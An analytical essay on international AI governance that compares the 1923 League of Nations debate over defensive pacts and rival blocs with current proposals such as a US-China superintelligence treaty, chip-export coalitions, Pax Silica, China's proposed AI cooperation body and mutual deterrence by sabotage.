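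A company in France could begin the 5 × 10²³ FLOP run without asking the Commission. If the run produced a general-purpose model, the company would have to document it and publish a summary of the training data. The extra duties for models with systemic risk normally start at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The Commission decides much less in advance than the inspectors in their proposal would, but it can act against a finished model anywhere in the Union.

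France has given up real authority here, since the Commission supervises these models and the French government cannot overrule it. But French ministers and members of the European Parliament elected by French voters took part in making the law. The Commission has to act on grounds set out in that law, and a company can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. A French company turned away by an American or Chinese inspector under the 2025 draft would have none of these safeguards.

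The rules for changing a threshold differ in a similar way. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Commission's power to update its FLOP thresholds without full parliamentary approval as a model for fast regulation. The European Parliament or the member states' ministers can still block a change, normally within three months. Elected politicians therefore keep a say, but the process is slower than under the Director-General, who can act at once.

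For the United States, the Commission is an outside body. Americans do not vote for the European Parliament, and an order from Brussels could shut an American company out of a large market. The company could still train the model in Ohio and sell it at home, so the order would restrict its business but leave the decision on training with American authorities. The Commission's powers are very new, and it is not yet clear how it would treat a model that many European businesses relied on.

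The EU example covers only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and that comparable exceptions exist across the countries it studied. Even governments that accept a common regulator for commercial models have kept control of military AI. Scher and colleagues' draft would also cover military chip clusters, so the EU's experience provides little evidence that states would accept this part of the draft, which is the most sensitive.

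### American and Chinese objections

The United States has made the clearest objection to outside control. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that Americans "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. He preferred national independence and sovereignty to management by bureaucrats. He repeated the rejection at an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

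That same month, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can assess evidence but cannot order a government to do anything. The American representative still called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States therefore seems unlikely to accept a Chinese inspector with the power to stop an American company.

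The American position leaves some room for verification, however. The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Using AI to check a treaty is different from letting a treaty body control AI, but his offer implies that countries may need a common way to establish what others are doing.

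China is more favourable to international institutions, though it also emphasises sovereignty. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI, and asked suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of other countries. The initiative does not commit China to admitting American inspectors to its data centres, or to letting an American official refuse a training run in Shanghai. A treaty in which national regulators made the decisions and foreign monitors only reported would be easier to reconcile with what both governments have said. But if one country's regulator approved a dangerous run, the other country would have to decide on its own how to respond.

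## Security guarantees and rival alliances

Articles 6 to 8 of the 1923 draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance let smaller groups of states add their own defence pacts, called complementary agreements, to the general guarantee. The drafters expected that threatened states would also want firmer promises from a few trusted allies. In 1924 Britain, Germany, Sweden, Japan and several other governments warned that such pacts might bring back the rival alliances of the years before 1914. Czechoslovakia answered that the pacts already existed and would continue whatever the League did.

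### Why the general guarantee was too slow

In its summary of the debate, the League of Nations traced the idea of complementary agreements to states that felt especially threatened. These states valued the general guarantee but would not reduce their armies in exchange for help that might come late or achieve little. The League's military experts agreed unanimously that help could be immediate and effective only if it followed a plan made in advance.

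States can do little military planning for a guarantee that protects every member against every other. If 50 states join, there are 2,450 possible pairs of attacker and victim (50 × 49), and the states that would help differ from case to case. Three neighbours who fear the same country need only three plans, one for an attack on each, so their general staffs can settle railway timetables, supply depots and commanders years ahead.

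Britain replied that without a plan, the Council might spend the full four days deciding who the aggressor was. Only then could the officers it appointed begin to plan a campaign. The Council would also have to agree on a commander, and nations are reluctant to put their troops under a foreign general. A small country might lose its capital in the meantime.

The text that the League of Nations sent to governments covered defensive agreements in three articles. Article 6 let two or more parties agree in advance what help they would give one another against aggression, as long as the agreement was purely defensive. Article 7 required the Council to examine each agreement before the League registered it, and to consider whether the cases of aggression in the agreement would also oblige the other parties to help. The Council could suggest changes. Other parties could join an agreement only with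 its members' consent. Article 8 let the members promise to carry out their plan immediately, and required only that they inform the Council of the measures they had taken.

Suppose that Czechoslovakia, Romania and Hungary have all joined the treaty, that the first two have a registered pact, and that fighting breaks out on the border between Czechoslovakia and Hungary:

1. Romania decides for itself that Hungary is the aggressor, sends the troops it has promised and informs the Council.
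2. The Council has four days to decide who the victim is. All three countries may attend, but their votes do not count unless the rest of the Council decides to count Romania's.
3. If the Council names Czechoslovakia as the victim, the other parties have to help it too.
4. If the Council names Hungary, Romania has to accept the finding, although its army may already be on Hungarian soil.
5. If the Council cannot agree, the general guarantee does not apply, and Romania can go on fighting under the pact.

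Finland worried that a pact member could refuse to help until the Council had taken all its unanimous decisions, and that help would then come too late. Article 8 said only that members "may" promise immediate action, so a pact without that promise could be read this way. A threatened state would presumably have insisted on one.

The Assembly's committee had changed these articles in September 1923. The August version, in the commission's report to the League of Nations, let states prepare for any aggression that they "may consider possible against any one of them", which came close to inviting them to name a likely aggressor. It also bound pact members to accept the Council's decision on which state was the aggressor "whatever may be the terms of the partial treaty". The committee removed both phrases. The second deletion probably made little legal difference, because the general promise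 to accept the Council's decision remained, but it removed the clearest statement that the Council had authority over allies.

### From one pact to two blocs

The bloc objection is that every defence pact is aimed at an enemy, even if its text names none, and that this enemy then looks for allies of its own. The objection is also that League supervision cannot prevent this while great powers remain outside the League, and that the Council will not make allies change course once they have gone to war. No single government made the whole argument, but every part of it appears in the replies that the League of Nations published.

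Germany explained most clearly how one pact leads to another. Its experts wrote that a state facing a hostile pact "would feel itself to be continually threatened" and would protect itself through military agreements with other states. They argued that the League was meant to replace groupings of powers with international organisation, but the draft would endorse the existing alliances.

Members of a complementary agreement could hardly have avoided planning against a particular country. The agreement's main advantage over the general guarantee was the advance plan, and officers cannot draw up railway timetables for a war without knowing the likely enemy. A pact that was more useful to its members would therefore look more threatening to the country they had planned against.

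Bulgaria approved the draft but warned that partial groupings produce rival groups and prepare the way for a return to military alliances. It wanted to allow pacts only if states concluded them under the League's auspices and proved beyond doubt that they were defensive. Greece called complementary agreements the most practical measure in the draft and insisted that they must stay defensive. On the same day, it sent the League a second letter accusing Bulgaria of violating its peace treaty for three years, an accusation Bulgaria denied in September.

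In paragraph 9, Britain attributed the fear of "alliances and counter-alliances" to others but acknowledged the objection's force. *English Objections* (1924), a short cable report in New Zealand's Wairarapa Age, left out that attribution and had Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald saying outright that the proposals tended to form rival groups.

The Netherlands objected to turning such treaties into a system and making them the basis of international order, though it did not dispute that states had the right to make them. It also saw that they could endanger disarmament. The Covenant treated an arms limit as a maximum, but allies depend on one another's armies and might begin to treat it as a minimum. A protector could then stop a weak country from cutting its forces further.

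The drafters' main safeguard was the Council's examination of each pact under Article 7. Britain replied that this did not overcome the difficulty, particularly while important nations remained outside the League. In 1924 these included the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union. A government outside the League had no vote on whether a pact against it was defensive, and it could not join the pact unless the members agreed. Spain doubted that supervision would work even for League members. It argued that people naturally favor their own cause and that pacts with high ideals would soon deteriorate.

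The Soviet Union accepted that local alliances were inevitable, but it thought no international organisation should recognise them or treat them as useful for preventing war. It objected even more to requiring the other parties to help these coalitions once fighting began. Once approved by the Council, a pact between two countries could draw in dozens of others that had never negotiated its terms.

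Germany and Britain both foresaw trouble if the allies acted first and the Council then disagreed with them. Germany thought the Council would very rarely reach a unanimous decision against an important coalition that had already changed the situation by acting. Even if it did, the Council could hardly direct armies that had marched with one side to join the other. Britain said in paragraph 10 that it could not contemplate such a conflict "with equanimity".

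This last part of the objection is the strongest, because it follows from the draft's own rules. If the Council failed to agree, the allies could carry on, so the unanimity rule favoured whoever moved first. The claim that a threatened state will find allies is weaker. It may find nobody willing, or it may decide that the pact has made an attack hopeless and try to improve relations instead.

### The case for supervised pacts

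Belgium and Latvia approved the pacts without answering the objection in detail. Belgium accepted combining partial agreements with a general guarantee, and Latvia called the pacts a practical measure in the current political situation. Latvia also promised to support any effort to make the general treaty more effective, which suggests that it saw the pacts as second best.

Beneš, replying for Czechoslovakia, argued that partial treaties were compatible with the Covenant and would continue to exist. He proposed that they operate under League supervision. He had a stake in such treaties, since he had done more than anyone to create the Little Entente, his country's alliance with Romania and the Kingdom of the Serbs, Croats and Slovenes. Czechoslovakia had also signed an alliance with France in January 1924, seven months before his reply.

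France argued that the new complementary agreements would be public and open for other states to join later, unlike the old alliances, which had been secret and limited to their members. Governments had an undeniable right to make pacts without consulting the League, but France expected them to submit their pacts to the Council voluntarily, because only a recognised pact would carry the general guarantee. France's plan to have the Council approve specific cases of aggression in advance would also have left the allies less room to invent an excuse for war.

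Poland went further and called the pacts the only genuine guarantees that could make disarmament possible, since general help depended on a series of League decisions. Lithuania unintentionally supported this argument six days later, when it replied that it could not promise to help Poland against an aggressor until Poland gave back the city of Vilna. This gave Poland reason not to rely on the goodwill of every party to the treaty.

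The Soviet Union and the Netherlands objected to giving pacts official standing and a claim on other countries' help. The argument that pacts exist anyway is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish them, but a weaker one to this objection. A government might take more risks with a neighbour if it expected most of the world to support its alliance.

France's incentive could also have had the opposite effect, though. A neutral Council member such as Sweden or Spain could have vetoed recognition of a pact that looked aggressive, and the allies would then have lost the automatic support of other states. They could still have kept their pact outside the treaty, as France's reply implied, and disclosure depended on their honesty. France, for example, had signed a secret military convention with Poland in 1921.

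### The Little Entente

Nobody can check these predictions directly, because the draft never took effect. But some of the defence pacts that European governments made between the wars resembled what Articles 6 to 8 would have allowed.

The members of the Little Entente, the first of these alliances, signed two-country treaties between August 1920 and August 1922, promising to help one another against an unprovoked attack by Hungary. Hungary had lost much of its territory after the war, and its neighbours feared that it would try to recover the land or restore the Habsburg dynasty. The treaties named Hungary, and the League published them in its treaty series.

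In October 1921 Charles, the last Habsburg king, returned to Hungary in his second attempt that year to reclaim the throne. The Little Entente's members began to mobilise. The Hungarian government defeated his supporters, arrested him and passed a law in November ending his rights to the crown. The Czechoslovak government probably saw this as successful deterrence, while the Hungarian government saw its neighbours threatening to invade over who should be king of Hungary.

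Some later events fit the bloc objection. France made treaties with all three members between 1924 and 1927, and in April 1927 Hungary signed a treaty of friendship with Italy, which had its own quarrel with the Kingdom of the Serbs, Croats and Slovenes. But Hungary had waited six years to sign such a treaty, and it would have wanted a strong ally anyway, because it wanted its land back.

The Little Entente supports both sides of the 1924 argument. It shows that, as Beneš said, states formed regional pacts before the League offered to recognise them. It also shows that a published pact can still be directed against another state. It does not show that the 1923 draft would have created more such pacts.

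Another defect of the Little Entente was that its members had promised to fight only against Hungary. In 1938 the main threat to Czechoslovakia came from Germany, and Romania and Yugoslavia had no duty under the alliance to fight Germany. A pact planned in detail for the war its members expect may be nearly useless in a different one.

### Locarno

The Locarno treaty of October 1925 offered a guarantee that included Germany, the former enemy. Germany, France and Belgium promised not to attack one another, and Germany agreed again to keep its troops out of the Rhineland, the region along its western border. Britain and Italy guaranteed the arrangement for both sides, so Britain would have to help France against a German attack and Germany against a French one.

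*The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence* reproduces the terms for settling disputes, under which disputes about legal rights would go to judges, whose decision the parties had to accept. Other disputes would go to a conciliation commission and, if that failed, to the League Council. A party that complained of a violation also had to take it to the Council. In a flagrant case the guarantors could act before the Council ruled, much as under Article 8 of the 1923 draft. But they promised to follow the Council's later recommendations if the members not involved in the fighting agreed unanimously.

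A League survey reprinted in *Defining International Aggression* criticized some security treaties, though not Locarno, for making no provision for coordinating help with the Council in an emergency. It called the treaties then in force "too involved, too complex". Britain had predicted in 1924 that the draft treaty would make international relations immensely complicated, and Europe ended up with similar complexity without adopting it.

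Locarno worked rather well for several years. Germany, one of the great powers whose absence from the League had worried Britain, joined in September 1926 with a permanent seat on the Council. The last Allied occupation troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of schedule. This is the best evidence from the period that a guarantee need not divide states into blocs, although economic recovery and the politicians of the day also helped.

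Germany did not accept its eastern borders as final at Locarno, however. It agreed only to arbitrate its disputes with Poland and Czechoslovakia, and Britain would not guarantee those borders. France therefore signed separate pacts with Poland and Czechoslovakia. Locarno was meant to reconcile enemies, but the Soviet Union, which had no part in it, feared that the western powers were drawing Germany into an anti-Soviet coalition. In April 1926 the Soviet Union and Germany signed a treaty in which each promised to stay neutral if the other was attacked.

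Impartiality also made military planning harder. Britain could not work out a detailed war plan with French generals against Germany while promising to defend Germany against France, and making both plans would have meant sharing secrets with both sides. Locarno avoided naming an enemy by giving up most of the advance planning that had been the reason for Article 6. A country that feared invasion within days would have found this hard to accept.

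### The Franco-Soviet pact and the Rhineland

Germany announced its withdrawal from the League in October 1933 and openly began to rearm in March 1935. On 2 May 1935 France and the Soviet Union signed a pact of mutual assistance against an unprovoked attack by a European state. They would first ask the League Council for a recommendation, but a protocol to the pact obliged them to help each other even if the Council made no recommendation or failed to agree. This obligation is close to what Article 8 would have allowed.

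In practice the pact promised much less. Pierre Laval, the French foreign minister, had made it compatible with Locarno, so French military help would effectively depend on the approval of Britain, Italy and Belgium. France also refused to negotiate a military convention. The two countries therefore had no joint war plan, even though the pact had given Germany a reason to complain.

The German government argued that the Franco-Soviet pact broke the Locarno treaty, because France could now decide for itself that Germany was the aggressor. The French Chamber of Deputies approved the pact on 27 February 1936. On 7 March German troops marched into the Rhineland, and Adolf Hitler cited the pact as justification. David Lloyd George, the former British prime minister, told the House of Commons that July that Hitler would have been "a traitor to the Fatherland" if he had not protected his country.

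The order of these events counts against the bloc objection, even though they seem to support it. Germany had left the League and begun rearming before France signed, so the pact was at least partly a response to Germany. France had also offered to let the Permanent Court of International Justice decide whether the pact was compatible with Locarno, but Germany sent troops into the Rhineland instead. If Germany had been mainly worried about a legal conflict, it would probably have accepted the offer.

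The pact still did some harm as a pretext. If it persuaded even a former British prime minister that Hitler had a reasonable grievance, the pact must have made a joint response harder to organise. The League Council found that Germany had violated its treaties, but no government forced the German troops to leave. A pact that gives the enemy a pretext can weaken the coalition behind it, even if the enemy never really feared the pact.

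Rival blocs also form without a League or general guarantee. Germany and Austria-Hungary allied in 1879, and France and Russia had responded with their own alliance by 1894. These alliances fit the claim that one pact leads to another, but they also mean that the rival blocs of the 1930s prove little about League-backed pacts. Blaming the pacts would require evidence that countries with them fared worse than similar countries without them.

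### Do defence pacts deter attacks?

Political scientists have tried to make that comparison with two centuries of data. Brett Ashley Leeds, of Rice University, argues that an alliance gives a potential attacker information about who is likely to intervene, and that the effect depends on what the allies have promised. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (Leeds 2003), each observation is an ordered pair of states in one year between 1816 and 1944. Leeds asked whether the first state started a militarised dispute with the second, meaning that it threatened, displayed or used force. A year with 60 states has 3,540 such pairs (60 × 59).

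Leeds used a regression, a statistical method that compares pairs of states with and without an alliance while allowing for other differences, such as military strength and distance. Disputes were less likely when allies had promised to defend the potential target. They were more likely when an outside power had promised the potential attacker either help in an offensive war or neutrality. Germany had a promise of neutrality when it invaded Poland in 1939, nine days after signing a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union.

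This theory offers some support for France's argument for public pacts, because a secret promise of defence cannot deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. But the results also offer some support to the critics, because they suggest that a rival's counter-alliance can increase the danger that the first pact reduced.

Jesse Johnson and Leeds (2011) extended the work beyond 1945 in *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?* They also tested whether states with protectors become more aggressive, as a small country might if it expects a great power to rescue it. They found that states with defence pacts faced fewer disputes and were no more likely to start them. If this is right, the worry that allies would exploit the general guarantee was probably exaggerated, though none of the pacts in the data was backed by quite that kind of guarantee.

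The allies' characteristics matter too, according to a later study that Leeds co-wrote. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) gives one estimate that a potential challenger is 25 per cent less likely to start a dispute. That effect is worth having but modest. If a state faced a 2 per cent chance of a dispute with a particular neighbour each year, the reduction would lower it to 1.5 per cent, or one dispute fewer every 200 years. A counter-alliance that then raised the risk by a third would cancel the benefit.

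Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged the deterrence finding in *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015). They pointed out that states with allies may differ from states without them in ways that a regression misses, so they compared how often states faced disputes and wars before and after forming a defensive alliance. They generally found no deterrent effect, and before the nuclear age new alliances tended to be followed by more conflict.

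Leeds and Johnson replied in 2017 that this result depended on the research design, and that the data still supported deterrence under a different design. For example, suppose a growing crisis would raise a country's annual risk of attack from 2 per cent to 6 per cent, but a new pact holds it at 4 per cent. A before-and-after comparison would show the risk doubling, even though the pact kept it a third lower than it would otherwise have been.

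It is just as easy to make the opposite error and credit a pact with safety it did not create. Suppose great powers offer pacts mostly to countries they would protect anyway, whose risk of attack is already only 1 per cent. Comparing these countries with others at 2 per cent would suggest that the pact had halved the risk, when it had not changed it. Modelling the formation and effects of alliances together is meant to remove both errors, and at least one study that attempted this found that alliances neither deter nor provoke.

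James Morrow tried to reconcile the two camps. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* starts from a formal model of when a pact should have each effect, and concludes that both camps had included cases that could not help settle the question. After reanalysing both sets of data, Morrow found suggestive evidence that alliances deter when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when they do not.

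Most of the pacts that worried governments in 1924 were directed against a recent enemy. Czechoslovakia had fought Hungary in 1919, and France had fought Germany until 1918. If Morrow is right, a pact revealed little that these rivals didn't already suspect about each other's intentions, and it may have made an attack less attractive. A pact would be more likely to provoke states that had not yet become enemies, because it may be the first clear sign of hostility between them.

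A pact's terms also seem to matter. Other research has found that some deterrent pacts make violent attacks on minor powers unlikely when a major power protects them, while pacts that allow pre-emptive defence can increase violent conflict. Article 8 was meant to cover only aggression that had begun. But allies who could judge this for themselves before the Council ruled might have treated an enemy's mobilisation as the start of an attack.

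These studies mostly count disputes and wars between pairs of states. The critics of 1924 were at least as worried about how many countries would fight in the next war. Suppose a pact deters half of all wars, cutting the annual chance of war from 4 per cent to 2, but the pact and the rival alliance it produces draw six countries into each war instead of two. The average number of countries entering a war each year would still rise, from 0.08 to 0.12.

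## AI coalitions and the states outside them

The governments that warned about rival alliances in 1924 were thinking mostly of Germany, a great power outside the treaty with good reason to seek allies. China would be the most important outsider in several of the AI coalitions that Americans have proposed or started. The same objection is much weaker against the most detailed treaty draft, because China would be one of its leaders and the outsiders would be weaker states.

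### Both rivals in one coalition

Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would promise each other not to build superintelligence and then try to stop everyone else from building it. Members would mainly gain assurance that nobody was building it in secret. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant states with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions if that fails.

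States that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to AI chips. The parties would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, measures against dangerous AI development in those states. A country could therefore face sanctions or even sabotage under a treaty it had never signed. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement cannot impose duties on a state without its consent, so that country would not be bound by the parties' promise not to retaliate against a measured attack.

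Scher and colleagues would pursue outsiders because a treaty that restrained only its members would give the lead to whoever refused to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Finke thinks a non-party with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can give states a legal ground for leaving a treaty.

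Denying a country new chips does little about the chips it already has. A thousand H100s would have cost about $31 million in 2025, at the price Scher and colleagues use, which many countries could afford. In two weeks to a month, those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft would allow its own members. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips would take years. The coalition would therefore have more time to stop an outsider from building a very large model than a medium-sized one.

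In the 1920s Hungary could turn to Italy for support, and Germany to the Soviet Union. A state outside this treaty would have no comparable protector if the United States and China both enforced it. It could cooperate with other outsiders, hide its work or join the treaty. Excluded states would therefore find it much harder to form a rival alliance, but only while the United States and China stayed together. If they quarrelled, either might start supplying chips to a friendly non-party, and the coalition would split into the blocs it was meant to avoid.

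The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent because two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, designed it together and submitted identical drafts in 1967. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, they and other suppliers began to coordinate their limits on nuclear exports. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and built bombs, but they never formed an alliance, and India and Pakistan were enemies. A secret network run from Pakistan by the engineer A. Q. Khan sold bomb-making technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

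Exclusion by both superpowers led to scattered national programmes and smuggling, but not to a rival bloc. This record is fairly reassuring about the risk of rival alliances, but less so about superintelligence, since Scher and colleagues believe that a single successful project anywhere could be fatal.

### When two powers decide for everyone

No government has formally proposed a two-power council for AI, so smaller states have not had to respond to one. Their objections to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty give a good idea of what they would say. India has long called that treaty discriminatory because it permanently divides countries into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. France and China did not join until 1992, even though the treaty allowed them nuclear weapons.

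Smaller powers have similar worries about AI. In January 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between hegemons and the largest cloud companies. He was not discussing a treaty, but a government that dislikes choosing between two powers would be unlikely to welcome those powers jointly making the choice for it.

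Smaller states may have more room to bargain between two hostile blocs than under a joint council. India took aid from both sides during the Cold War. A country that wants data centres today can seek better terms from Washington by raising the possibility of a deal with Beijing, but it would lose this leverage if the two agreed on a common chip policy. To Brazil, a council of rivals could look like a bloc directed against everyone else, even though it would reduce the danger of war between its members.

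Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects where power over AI lies, and that a small group can change the rules faster. They would let it expand to include states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. This would help the Netherlands, because every maker of the most advanced chips needs Dutch machines, but it would not help Brazil. The states with the least influence over the treaty would therefore also have the weakest claim to a seat.

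A better argument for the council is that smaller states would share in the protection. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a Brazilian gains as much as an American from a treaty that prevents it. That argument supports the limits but gives little reason to prefer any particular administrator. Two powers could use the same council to keep competitors away from profitable and fairly harmless AI.

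### Allies against a rival

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", calling the plan an "entente strategy". The coalition would secure its supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to the hardware. It would gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Eventually, its adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

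The German experts of 1924 had to argue that a supposedly general system would turn into a bloc. Amodei's coalition would be a bloc from the start, with a stated purpose and an intended opponent. His proposal depends on the opponent giving up before it catches up or attacks. A government that expects to be permanently weaker has a reason to act early, and Taiwan's chip production would be an obvious target.

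Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different objection that month, arguing that nobody knew how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build, so the winner would lose as well. Amodei has since changed his emphasis. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, he called in September 2026 for deliberately pacing frontier AI.

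Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer, had suggested a milder coalition in "Chips for Peace", published in July 2024. The United States and the allies that dominate the chip supply chain would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping non-members from undermining either effort. They would offer chip exports as a reward and withhold them as a penalty. The title recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries.

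O'Keefe's version threatens outsiders less, because its stated test is how a country regulates AI rather than which side it is on. If China could pass that test and be admitted, the coalition might grow into something like Scher and colleagues' treaty. If members refused to admit China whatever it did, the regulatory test would make little difference to Beijing.

The American government has since started its own coalition. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it offered American hardware, models and software to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed at the start. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026 and India in February. China, which processes most of the world's rare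 earth metals, is the reason for much of the declaration, though the text does not name it.

Pax Silica is a political declaration. Members do not promise to defend one another, and none has a legal right to another's chips. Signing it gave Singapore little protection when the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on 16 November 2026. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The department wanted to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres abroad, and it exempted companies headquartered in the United States.

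A member of the coalition needs American permission for each shipment, while an American company in a neighbouring country may not need it. The rule closes a gap, since renting a chip in Malaysia can be as useful as owning one in China. But Romania complained in 1924 that it could not plan around help that someone else would decide on later, and a Singaporean data centre company could make a similar complaint about American permission.

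### China's alternative

On 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. China suggested basing the organization in the city. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China offered to share its experience and products, particularly with developing countries.

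The timing suggests that the proposal was probably in part a reply to Washington, but China had already supported an international AI institution in 2023, so the American plan can't be its only cause. Unlike the alliances of the 1920s, the proposed organisation would be open to any country and wouldn't require anyone to fight. China could use it to win support for its own technical standards, and countries that adopt one power's standards may find it expensive to change sides.

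| Coalition | What members gain | Main outsiders | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Assurance that other members are not building superintelligence, and chips for approved uses | Any state that refuses to sign | Join, hide its work or try to divide the two leaders |
| Chips for Peace | A share of the benefits in return for regulation | States that will not or may not meet the conditions | Regulate and apply, or build its own chips |
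| Amodei's coalition of democracies | Military superiority and shared benefits | Adversaries of the democracies | Build its own chips, find allies or accept the terms later |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supplies, with no guarantee | China, though the declaration does not name it | Build its own chips and restrict exports of minerals |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Help with developing and using AI | None by rule; the United States is the likeliest to refuse | Stay out at little immediate cost |

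### Why a counter-bloc would be short of chips

Two countries without advanced chips gain little by working together, whereas in the 1920s any two countries with armies could form a useful alliance. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced processors. South Korean and American firms make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all depend on the United States for security or trade.

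China can still find governments that resent American controls, but for now it has few chips to offer them. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would use AI servers with chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. She withdrew the remark within about a day. The American government had warned the previous week that using such chips anywhere might violate its export rules. A threatened state's search for partners drove much of interwar diplomacy, and Malaysia's quick retreat suggests that this search is harder when the partners need supplies from the other side.

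Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely the bottlenecks in the supply chain are to loosen. China is trying hard to loosen them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the kind of machine only ASML sells. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, and Reuters's sources thought 2030 was a more realistic date for that than the official goal of 2028.

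### Do export controls create the rival they fear?

Jensen Huang, who led the chip company Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that American controls mostly helped Chinese chipmakers by giving them a protected market. Some evidence supports this. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later China barred foreign AI chips from data centres that received state money, according to Reuters.

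Washington then allowed sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, but demand was weak. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent describes "a paucity of orders" as the Chinese try to build their own supply, though he thinks they are probably many years behind. If that explains the weak demand, loosening the controls did not persuade China to depend on American chips again. Chinese buyers might also have held back because they expected Washington to reverse the decision.

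China wanted its own chip industry long before the broad American export controls of October 2022, and had set up a large state fund for it in 2014. It would have built chips without the controls, much as Hungary would have wanted an ally whatever treaties its neighbours signed. The controls probably did change what Chinese companies buy. They had preferred Nvidia's better chips, but many now have to buy from domestic suppliers, which helps those suppliers improve.

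Chip export controls can slow China for several years and still make it more independent afterwards. Whether the delay is worth that depends on when dangerous AI systems arrive. A person who expects superintelligence by 2030 will value the delay. If it arrives in 2045, China may have its own complete supply chain, and the controls will have helped create a second source of chips for countries outside the American coalition.

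For a joint treaty, Scher and colleagues rely on the concentrated chip supply chain to track new chips and keep them from smugglers. An alliance of democracies that uses chip supplies against China gives China a reason to end that concentration, and so weakens a tool the United States and China would need if they ever decided to enforce limits together.

China can also respond without allies. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need licences to export many products containing Chinese rare earth metals, which are used in electric motors and chip-making equipment. It suspended the measure for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, but threatened countermeasures again after the American rule of November 2026. This looks more like mutual economic pressure than two alliances slowly forming, and each side could hurt the other's suppliers without allies.

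Two parts of the interwar argument still apply quite well to a coalition of allies. Everyone knows whom the coalition is meant to restrain, whatever its text says, and nobody supervises it, whereas the League Council would at least have examined the pacts of 1923. By Morrow's account of when alliances provoke other states, the coalition should alarm China only moderately, because China and the United States were already rivals. But Indonesia or Brazil might reasonably take a licence requirement as a first sign that Washington does not trust them.

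The fear that allies would drag one another into a wider war applies less well to Pax Silica, because no member has to fight if another loses its supply of minerals or chips. But Japan, South Korea and Australia have separate defence treaties with the United States, and a war over Taiwan would threaten the coalition's main chip factories from the first day.

### Mutual deterrence without a treaty

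A third possibility, which needs no coalition, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state nearing superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spies or hackers who quietly spoil training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Since every great power can do this to the others, none can expect to build superintelligence first.

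Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres away from cities. They also want rivals to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, an interest the United States and China share.

Under a balance kept by sabotage, no outside body would decide anything, so neither Norway nor Canada could have complained about losing control of its army. But states that cannot sabotage anyone would have to tolerate whatever balance the great powers reached or ask one of them for protection. A promise of protection would bring back the guarantees that worried governments in 1924.

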